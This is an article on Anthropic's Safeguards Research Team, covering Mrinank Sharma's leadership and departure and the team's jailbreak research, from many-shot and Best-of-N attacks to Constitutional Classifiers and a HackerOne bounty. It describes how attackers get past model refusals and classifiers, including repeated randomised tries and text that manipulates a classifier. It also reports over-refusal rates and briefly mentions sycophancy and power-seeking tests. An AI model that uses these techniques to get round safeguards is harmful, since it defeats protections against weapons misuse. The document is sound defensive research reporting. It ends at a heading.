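# Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and its work on jailbreak robustness

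## The team, its purpose and its leadership

The Safeguards Research Team is part of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The team studies how people get language models to help with things the models should refuse, especially weapons, and builds defences. Its best-known work is Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens Claude's inputs and outputs. Mrinank Sharma led the team from its launch in February 2025 until he left Anthropic a year later.

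A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks are unreliable, working on one question but failing on the next or getting an answer too vague to use. A *universal jailbreak* is a single prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain, such as biological weapons. *Red teaming* means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

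A *classifier* is a model that scores text as harmful or harmless and can block it. Someone has to choose the score at which blocking starts, and a stricter setting stops more attacks but also more innocent questions. A harmless exchange that the classifier flags is a *false positive*. If the system then blocks it, this is an over-refusal, as when a biology student asks about a toxin for an exam. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, even small error rates matter. A classifier that wrongly blocked one harmless exchange in a hundred would block ten thousand in every million.

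### Formation and place in the company

Anthropic introduced the team on its Alignment Science blog, just after releasing the first Constitutional Classifiers paper. The post named Sharma as lead and listed nine members: Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou. The team planned to work on jailbreak robustness, automated red teaming, and monitoring for misuse (people doing harm with a model) and misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). It also planned to run some projects through MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, and to work closely with the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship the company started as a pilot in December 2024.

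The name is slightly older than the announcement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) already carried the byline "Safeguards Research Team, Anthropic". That byline doesn't reliably show who belonged to the team, because the paper has 43 authors, many of them from elsewhere. They include all of the nine listed members except Jones.

Anthropic also has a much larger organisation called Safeguards, which is easy to confuse with the research team. Safeguards builds the deployment infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms into the products and maintains the usage policies. According to an Anthropic job advertisement, *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards*, its engineers build systems to detect everything from single policy violations to coordinated attacks. The research team was supposed to give Safeguards new methods and learn quickly from it whether they worked in practice.

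The team's place in Anthropic's organisation is less clear. A March 2025 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, placed it in the broader safeguards organisation and listed Alignment Science, which studies how to steer and control powerful AI systems, as another team it worked with. By August 2025, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness* offered what looks like the same job, with the same projects and reading list, on a "Robustness Team" that belonged to both Alignment Science and the safeguards organisation. Wei's résumé, *Jerry Wei Research Resume*, lists his post as "Alignment Science / Safeguards Research". The researchers most likely reported through Alignment Science while working for Safeguards, but Anthropic has not stated this explicitly.

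### The layers of defence against misuse

Classifiers are one of several barriers that keep attackers from getting dangerous help from a model. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat control of a model's capabilities as a separate goal from alignment. It sorts these barriers into three kinds, all of which Anthropic has worked on: control over the training data, changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and guardrails around the finished system. The paper argues for combining them because each kind fails in a different way.

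Developers can intervene earliest by changing the text a model learns from. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), with Sharma as last author, used a classifier to find and remove harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which cut the margin above random guessing by a third, with no loss on tests of general knowledge, code and prose. The models trained on unfiltered data were not far above chance, so the result is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a frontier model.

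Filtering also removes useful knowledge, since the same facts serve vaccine research and weapons. Later work has tried to keep the knowledge but isolate it within the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, including Jones (2025), confined dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters, which a developer can delete after training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put it in modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. They tested this on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

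The next layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the classifier paper, gives the example of a request for help producing biological or chemical weapons. Jailbreaks exist because this layer can fail. The same model reads the attacker's prompt and has to refuse it, so a prompt that confuses the model about the task can also confuse it about whether to refuse.

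Classifiers are separate from the model they protect, so an attacker has to fool both at once. Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and restricted content. Anthropic calls that list a constitution, but it is a different document from the one that describes Claude's character. The Safeguards organisation is responsible for these classifiers in production. Its newly arrived head wrote in a 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that classifiers and probes (cheap detectors that read a model's internal activity) ran over every turn of conversation with Claude Opus, then the company's strongest line of models. The head added that the work is difficult because legitimate security testing and a cyberattack can look nearly identical in a single exchange, as can a biology lesson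 and the early steps of making a weapon.

The last layer of defence is monitoring, which can pick up a pattern spread over many conversations or accounts, and the company can then close those accounts. Anthropic's April 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, lists identifying malicious organisations and accounts as one of the research tasks. Such enforcement tends to come after the misuse. That may be good enough for a scam, but the harm from a weapon recipe may already be done once the attacker has the answer, so the layers that act before or during the answer matter more.

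### The case for blocking universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has worried mainly about people without expert training. In May 2025 it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. These are deployment and security measures from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It applied them because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic science backgrounds to obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to a company statement quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on data filtering.

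An expert may need only a hint, but a novice needs a long series of answers, each detailed enough to follow, and usually cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Suppose a project takes twenty correct answers in a row. If an unreliable jailbreak yields a correct answer 80 percent of the time, the chance of getting all twenty is about 1 percent. With a universal jailbreak that works 99 percent of the time, it is about 82 percent. These figures are illustrative, and an attacker can try again, but that helps less when the attacker does not know which attempt was right.

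So a defence that stops universal jailbreaks should remove most of the danger that the model adds for novices, even if narrower tricks occasionally get through. Researchers might also be able to achieve this, whereas nobody knows how to make a model that never leaks anything. Red teamers can test their progress by looking for a single strategy that works across the domain.

The argument assumes that missing knowledge is a real bottleneck for attackers, as opposed to materials or laboratory skill, and that they will not patiently combine twenty different narrow jailbreaks. It applies much better to a true novice than to a half-trained graduate student who is stuck on one step, for whom a single leaked answer might be enough.

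Open-weight models are the most obvious difficulty, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without a classifier. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that works on open models, says that refusal training and input filters are only plausibly effective when users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. One commenter on the Safeguards hiring post gave open-weight models as a reason to work on something else, estimating that they were then 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The commenter added that thieves might steal the weights of closed models, and that most misuse through company interfaces would involve models from companies other than Anthropic.

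Even at the long end of that estimate, freely downloadable models would by mid-2026 have matched the general ability of Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections. They might still lag in biology, because a developer could have filtered the training data.

Safeguards on Claude therefore mostly delay misuse rather than prevent it. A delay of six months or a year may still be worth having if each new generation of models brings new dangers and defenders use the time. Replying to the commenter, an Anthropic employee who had come from Google DeepMind argued that good safeguards at one company push others to follow, and recalled being influenced at DeepMind by what Anthropic did. According to another reply, Anthropic also planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. A different commenter thought the work mattered mainly for misalignment, because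 methods for catching people who misuse a model may also help catch a model that misbehaves. This argument seems the strongest, because it would hold even if open-weight models caught up completely. EleutherAI prefers to filter the training data, a protection that stays with the weights when they are shared. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search tool.

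Another objection is that safeguards allow companies to deploy more advanced AI systems. Anthropic's March 2025 advertisement gave priority to techniques that would "enable the safe deployment of more advanced AI systems". Someone who thinks those systems should not exist yet will read that phrase as an admission that safeguards help bring them about. If a company has promised to hold back a model until it has adequate protections, a team that makes protections effective and inexpensive also makes it easier to release that model.

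Critics of Anthropic have made the broader form of this complaint. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety contrasted the company's safety branding with what it called a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton co-authored the first classifier paper, which gives the remark some weight here, though neither Benton nor the Center for AI Safety directed the criticism at classifiers.

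If competition is as strong as Benton assumes, companies will probably release their models with or without good classifiers, and it is better that they have them. But the objection still holds in one respect, which is that success against misuse could make a release look safer than it is. A classifier that blocks weapons questions does nothing about a model that pursues goals of its own, and Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, acknowledged in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

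### Sharma's leadership and departure

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the launch of the "new research team" under February 2025, and the launch post names Sharma as the team's lead. Some news summaries mistakenly date Sharma's leadership of the team to 2023, the year Sharma joined the company.

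The research was not limited to jailbreaks. Before the team existed, Sharma had studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma was first author of the original classifier paper and last author of its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026). A final project, unrelated to weapons, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was weakening people's judgement. It found cases in which Claude validated persecution narratives or wrote entire personal messages that users then seemed to send word for word.

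Sharma's last day was 9 February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) printed the resignation letter in full. Much of the letter is warm. Sharma praised colleagues for their "willingness to make difficult decisions". Sharma was also proud of helping to put defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into production, writing one of the first AI safety cases (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), and working recently on "internal transparency mechanisms" meant to help the company live up to its values.

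In the passage of the letter that made headlines, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a whole set of connected crises. Sharma also described repeatedly seeing how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", personally, in wider society, and inside an organisation that constantly faces "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma gave no example, named no decision, product or person, and did not say where the pressure came from. Nor did Sharma claim that the team's safeguards had failed or that anyone had overruled the team's advice. Sharma's stated plans were to write, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and do more coaching and community work.

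The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* discussed Sharma's resignation alongside Anthropic's fundraising and defence work, and interpreted Sharma as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles. That interpretation may be right, but the letter does not go that far, and its complaint about pressure applies to Sharma and society at large as much as to the company. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and pointed out that Sharma had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Both corrections are consistent with how the company had described the team from the start. CNN did not report any response from Anthropic about the pressures themselves.

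Anthropic does not appear to have publicly named a successor. Hubinger leads alignment science rather than this team, and Dave Orr heads the larger Safeguards organisation, as Willison (2026) noted in June. Anthropic mentions neither the Safeguards Research Team nor a lead for it on the November 2026 version of its alignment research page, so it is not public whether the team is still part of Alignment Science or still exists under its old name. The Safeguards organisation has set up its own research arm, Safeguards Labs, which was hiring in April 2026 to prototype new defences and test them on small portions of live traffic.

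The work has continued. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated red-teaming system. The company said it had compared the system's performance on its biological weapons classifiers with that of outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding jailbreaks. Automated red teaming was one of the areas that Sharma's group set out to study in February 2025, but Anthropic did not name the team that built the system.

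## Studies of how jailbreaks scale and how quickly they can be blocked

Between April 2024 and February 2025, Sharma and Ethan Perez, another Anthropic researcher, co-wrote five papers about jailbreaks and other rare failures of language models. Four came out in 2024, before the Safeguards Research Team was named, and the fifth appeared in the month Anthropic announced the team. Jones, Tong and Peng, all founding members, each worked on at least one. Many of the other co-authors came from universities or the MATS programme. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in these experiments, so the success rates describe systems from 2023 and 2024. The broader patterns may still apply to newer models, and other researchers have retested some of them.

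### Attacks that improve with more examples or more tries

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of these papers, tested how a model's answer to a harmful question changes as the prompt grows to include more examples of harmful behaviour. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer fell roughly as a *power law*, in proportion to n^−α, where n is the number of examples and α is a constant that depends on the model and the task. This quantity is zero when a harmful answer is certain and grows as one becomes less likely.

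Standard safety training raised the number of examples the attack needed but did not reduce α, and the same was true of training the model specifically to refuse such prompts. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reported the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Screening worked better than training. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 percent in one case, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's shorter post about the research.

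Best-of-N jailbreaking relies on repetition instead. John Hughes of the speech recognition company Speechmatics led the work with Sara Price and Aengus Lynch of MATS. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes software that makes small random changes to a harmful request, sends it to the model and has another model grade the answer. The software repeats this until it gets a harmful answer or has made N tries. The researchers ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and checked the flagged answers by hand. An answer counted if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete, which is a much lower bar than for a universal jailbreak.

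For six commercial models, the attack succeeded on the following percentages of requests:

| Model | Text, 100 tries | Text, 1,000 tries | Text, 10,000 tries | Images, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 85 | 95 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 85 | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 74 | 89 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 63 | 78 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 42 | 64 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 30 | 50 | 25 |

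When the researchers asked each question once in its plain form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With spoken requests and 7,200 tries, the attack succeeded on 59 percent of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71 percent for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and the speech version of GPT-4o, and 87 percent for DiVA, an open model. Making 100 tries at every request cost only about $14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 10,000 tries about $1,350.

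Specialised defences gave only limited protection. The attack succeeded 52 percent of the time on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful text. Cygnet, a commercial system that adds undisclosed defences to circuit breakers, held the success rate to 5 percent, but the rate rose to 67 percent after the researchers adapted the attack to it.

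When sent again, a successful Best-of-N prompt produced another harmful answer only about 30 percent of the time for text, 25 percent for images and 15 percent for audio. An attacker therefore has to run a new search for each question and needs some way to recognise a good answer, which a novice may lack. Thousands of strange-looking requests should also be easy to detect through monitoring. But an attacker can shorten the search considerably by combining methods. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding a many-shot prompt that worked on only 6.3 percent of requests by itself cut the number of tries Best-of-N needed by a factor of 28.

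### Why extra tries bring slower and slower gains

Hughes and colleagues found that another power law fitted most of their results:

−log(ASR) = a × N^−b

ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side is 0.89 at 100 tries, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000, so it falls by nearly half with each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, 100,000 tries would succeed on about 88 percent of the requests. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They tended to predict too low a rate for the models that were easiest to break.

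The power law is surprising because simple probability suggests that an attack should succeed much faster. If tries at a single question are independent and equally likely to work, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. For example, if each try has a 0.1 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, after 1,000 tries and only about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

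*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the Best-of-N study, traced the slower curve to differences in difficulty between questions. If half the questions in a test had a 1 percent chance of being broken on each try and the other half had a 0.01 percent chance, 100 tries would break 32 percent of them on average, 1,000 tries 55 percent and 10,000 tries 82 percent. If every question had a 0.1 percent chance, the figures would be 10 percent, 63 percent and nearly 100 percent. The mixed test starts faster because of the easy questions, then slows down because only hard ones remain.

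When questions vary in difficulty, the average can follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this happens exactly when the density of very hard questions also follows a power law. Near p = 0, the density must be proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the attack's chance of success on a question in a single try. This also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. Llama 3 8B was jailbroken faster than any power law because the attack eventually succeeded on every question, with no group of very hard ones to slow it down.

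The most direct retest suggests that the law is only approximate. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the exponent kept rising with the number of tries instead of staying constant. On two of the models, Biroli fitted power laws to the first 100 tries and extended them to 10,000. The resulting estimates of the share of questions still unbroken were off by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the grader.

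Unlike the original experiments, most of Biroli's added noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing the text, although a check that changed individual characters gave similar results. A human audit found that only 14 percent of the answers flagged by the main automatic grader were harmful. The result still held with a stricter grader, and it fits the low predictions that Hughes and colleagues had already seen. If the exponent rises, a short test will lead defenders to underestimate what a patient attacker can achieve.

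Biroli did not test frontier models, citing the computing cost and the companies' terms of service. Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of Best-of-N on current commercial models. The nearest evidence comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested attacks that refine a prompt step by step. With one such method, 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and later steps added fewer and fewer. This pattern seems to reflect the same mixture of easy and hard cases, but refined prompts are not independent tries, so the results don't test the law.

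### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A company can test a model on thousands of prompts before release, but users may then send it billions, so a failure that never occurs in testing can occur often in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small-scale tests. Jones and Tong led the work, with co-authors from the research institute Mila and the University of California, Berkeley.

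A prompt that gets a refusal once might still get a harmful answer once in every 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, and their method uses it, although an ordinary test does not measure it. Most of the danger usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how much the highest probability will rise as the number of prompts grows.

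They first estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ, and a and b are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the Best-of-N law. With 1,000 test prompts, the top ten cover the range from the worst 1 percent to the worst 0.1 percent. Extending the line to the worst 0.001 percent gives an estimate for the most dangerous prompt among 100,000. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, justifies this extrapolation by showing that the far tails of many distributions take one of a few shapes.

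To check the forecasts, the researchers used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one trained to help but not to refuse, to write prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of replies. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

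Across all the test sizes, only 72 percent did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method that used only the top ten. Even a rough forecast may be better than assuming that a failure absent from the test will never happen.

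In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that indicated useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for behavior other than misuse. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the method predicted its highest probability of choosing the bad option with an average error of 0.05.

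The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, still far fewer than in real use. They also assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as the test prompts. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose behaviour stays similar over time, but attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working. Developers can use the method to predict that more of the same attack will eventually succeed, but not to anticipate a new kind of attack.

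### Repairing the guard after an attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a developer can repair a defence after seeing very few examples of a new attack, rather than how to build a perfect defence. The researchers assumed that some attacks would always get through, and noted that people had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release. Peng started the project at MATS before joining Anthropic.

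After someone notices a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many similar prompts that make other harmful requests, a step the researchers call *jailbreak proliferation*. The developer then uses these prompts, along with harmless ones, to update a filter that screens users' messages.

To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six known attack strategies. For each strategy, they prepared new prompts of the kind the defender had seen and altered versions it had not seen. They tested GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, all guarded by Llama Guard 2. They also used real questions from chatbot users to check how many harmless prompts the repaired system would refuse.

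The researchers compared five kinds of repair:

- retraining the guard on the generated attacks
- filtering prompts with text patterns written by a language model
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the guard the most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt
- adding protective text to the end of the user's prompt

Retraining the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the kind the guard had seen and more than 15 for altered versions. Text patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but were much less effective against altered ones. The retrained guard let through an average of 12 percent of attacks across both kinds when no examples were generated, and about 1.3 percent with 1,000 attempts at generating examples per strategy.

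Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly, partly because the guard had trained on questions from the same collection. The altered attacks were also probably easier to block than real ones, because the researchers chose them in advance. A real attacker could probe the repaired guard for attacks it still missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew about the repair method might design attacks to evade it.

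Rapid repair depends on noticing the attack first. In the experiment, the defender received examples of successful jailbreaks automatically, but a company has to find them through monitoring, bug bounties or user reports. The attack keeps working until the company has tested and released a fix. That delay may be acceptable if misuse requires a long series of answers, but not if one answer can do serious damage. Anthropic later added rapid repair to the protections on its live products, alongside classifiers meant to stop most attacks from the start.

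### The difficulty of defending a single topic

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) examined whether jailbreaks are easier to prevent when a model must refuse only one thing, helping someone make a bomb, while keeping all its other abilities. Tony Wang of MIT and Hughes led the study, with co-authors from several universities and Anthropic. They counted an answer as a failure only if it added correct and specific technical details that were not in the prompt, went well beyond an encyclopedia entry, and would let a schoolchild build a lethal device.

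People graded the answers because any program good enough to grade them could also serve as the filter, which would then get a perfect score by definition. The attackers knew more than the public usually does, including the instructions given to the classifiers, but they had no access to the models' weights.

Every defence failed against at least one attack. The defences had to block only one topic, but there were still many ways to ask about it. Seven commercial models with ordinary safety training mostly resisted old jailbreaks, but a prompt that the researchers tuned by hand for each model succeeded at least 20 percent of the time on every model and 100 percent of the time on GPT-4o. The researchers then trained three versions of a model to refuse 3,725 known attacks. This blocked nearly all similar attacks, but the hand-written prompt still succeeded between 10 and 60 percent of the time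 on the three versions.

Classifiers needed a different measure, since a strict enough threshold will block anything. The researchers calculated what share of ordinary requests each classifier would have to refuse to stop every successful attack, and counted it as broken if that share exceeded 5 percent. All five existing classifiers failed this test. The strongest, which used GPT-4o, withstood old jailbreaks, automated attacks and the hand-written prompt, but failed completely against text designed to manipulate the classifier itself. A more capable classifier is better at recognizing harmful content, but it may also be better at following an attacker's instructions.

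Wang and colleagues therefore built a *transcript classifier*, which reads the user's request and the model's answer together. The system marks the conversation as material to judge, so the classifier is less likely to obey instructions inside it. The classifier works through a checklist of questions before giving a verdict, and a separate program blocks the answer if any check fails or the verdict does not have the expected form. Defending against four of the five types of attack, including the manipulation that had defeated the others, required the system to refuse only 0.12 percent of ordinary requests. In a public challenge, participants found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these attacks to improve the classifier's instructions.

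The transcript classifier failed on what should have been the easiest test, a set of 321 old jailbreaks. One of them got past it consistently, although several simpler classifiers caught all 321. An attacker who finds such a jailbreak can use it repeatedly. The classifier gave a yes-or-no verdict and had no threshold to tighten, so it could have stopped this attack only by refusing everything. Wang and colleagues blamed the limits of writing a classifier's instructions by hand and suggested training it on examples instead, which is how Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers.

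## The first Constitutional Classifiers and the attempts to break them

Training a classifier requires many examples of dangerous and harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write them, following the rules in a constitution. Anthropic can therefore change what the classifiers block by editing the rules and generating new data, without collecting real conversations about weapons.

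### Turning written rules into training data

The constitution that Anthropic published covers chemical weapons. Its harmful section lists the stages of a weapons project involving the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, from obtaining ingredients to releasing the finished agent. It also covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless section is much longer and includes school chemistry, cooking, batteries and cleaning products. It also includes crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting, because Anthropic wanted these classifiers to catch only content about chemical weapons.

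Training on data from the harmless half improved robustness by more than 40 percent, even though those examples contain nothing to block. A classifier that cannot tell a school experiment from weapons work gives both similar scores, so its developers have to set the blocking threshold high enough to let the experiment through, and attacks get through as well.

To produce the data, the researchers had a helpful-only model write questions on every topic in the constitution, followed by both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks and combining these changes. They also added ordinary harmless conversations from outside contractors, not from Claude's users.

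Finally, the researchers used automated red teaming to generate training data. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it plan and write whole attack conversations. Many of these attacks got an answer to something other than the original harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. So the researchers kept an attack only if the resulting answer overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. They balanced the attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

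Attacks and innocent questions together generally made up less than 2 percent of the training data. The researchers left both out when training the later chemical weapons classifiers because the innocent questions resembled forbidden ones too closely and made the data noisier.

### Stopping an answer midway

Two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models, screen Claude's conversations. The input classifier reads what the user sends. It receives the conversation inside a fixed prompt that includes a question about whether it is harmful, and answers by predicting the next word. The output classifier reads only Claude's answer, so it could miss a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside the question. The researchers therefore also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

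Claude's answers appear on the screen as the model writes them. If the output classifier had to wait for the complete answer, users would have to wait too. The classifier therefore estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

In training, the classifier minimises this loss:

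L = λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens of the probability that the answer is harmful. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. For a harmful answer it equals −log(p_k), which is about 0.1 for an estimate of 90 percent and 2.3 for an estimate of 10 percent. The loss adds up this penalty over all positions, so recognising a harmful answer early lowers the total. L_NTP, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, keeps the classifier from drifting too far from normal language modelling, and λ sets its weight.

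There is a complication, which is that the system cannot take back a decision to stop. A harmless answer with one suspicious sentence in the middle gets cut off there, even if the score would have fallen again by the end. To reflect this, the researchers gradually changed what p_k meant during training:

p_k = (1 − ω) × s_k + ω × max(s_1, …, s_k)

The score at token k is s_k, and the last term is the highest score so far. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. By then a single false alarm adds to the classifier's loss at every later token, so it learns to raise its score only when it is confident. Using the highest score from the start of training can make training unstable, because each update is then based on only one token.

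An output classifier that predicted a word, as the input classifier does, was more accurate in the researchers' tests, but the scoring version made it easier to check an answer while Claude was still writing it.

### The bounty on a prototype

The first large test took place on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay people to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was guarded by classifiers built from the same model. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered.

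Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they usually describe the effort as more than 3,000 hours. They based the estimate on when participants sent queries, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Those participants may have overstated their hours, so the true figure could be lower.

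Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine contained answers to more than six at that level. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best single report contained answers to five questions, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports. One report appeared to succeed completely because a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

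These results depend heavily on how the researchers measured detail. For each question, they sampled five answers from a helpful-only model and had a language model compile the key points into a grading rubric. Another model then counted how many of these points a participant's answer included. An answer earned money if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. For example, if helpful-only answers covered an average of 8 points on a 12-point rubric, a participant's answer needed 4.

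Such a checklist gives points for the right words even if the answer is useless. Many of the highest-scoring reports came from people who had asked a vaguer and more innocent question, or had got a very long answer that happened to cover many points. The researchers read these answers and found many that nobody could have followed to make a weapon, so the scores probably exaggerate how much the attackers achieved. But the researchers acknowledge that the grading could also miss harmful answers, and since the helpful-only model supplied the standard, an answer could match it closely and still be wrong.

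Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial success and published the results, which support Willison's point to some extent. More than 30 reports contained at least half the detail on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest, so the protection was much weaker for some kinds of dangerous knowledge than for others.

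A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, said it often refused basic, innocent questions about biology and chemistry, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review. The bounty showed that people found this very strict filter hard to beat, but Anthropic could not have released it to customers.

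The researchers later reran a random tenth of the bounty prompts to measure how much each part of the system contributed. The attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time on a helpful-only model and 14 percent on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5 percent. The first two rates are low probably because participants had reworded their questions so much that even an unguarded model no longer gave the forbidden information. Improved classifiers for the same ten questions performed even better and refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, though the participants had not aimed their attacks at that version.

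### The automated test of a less strict system

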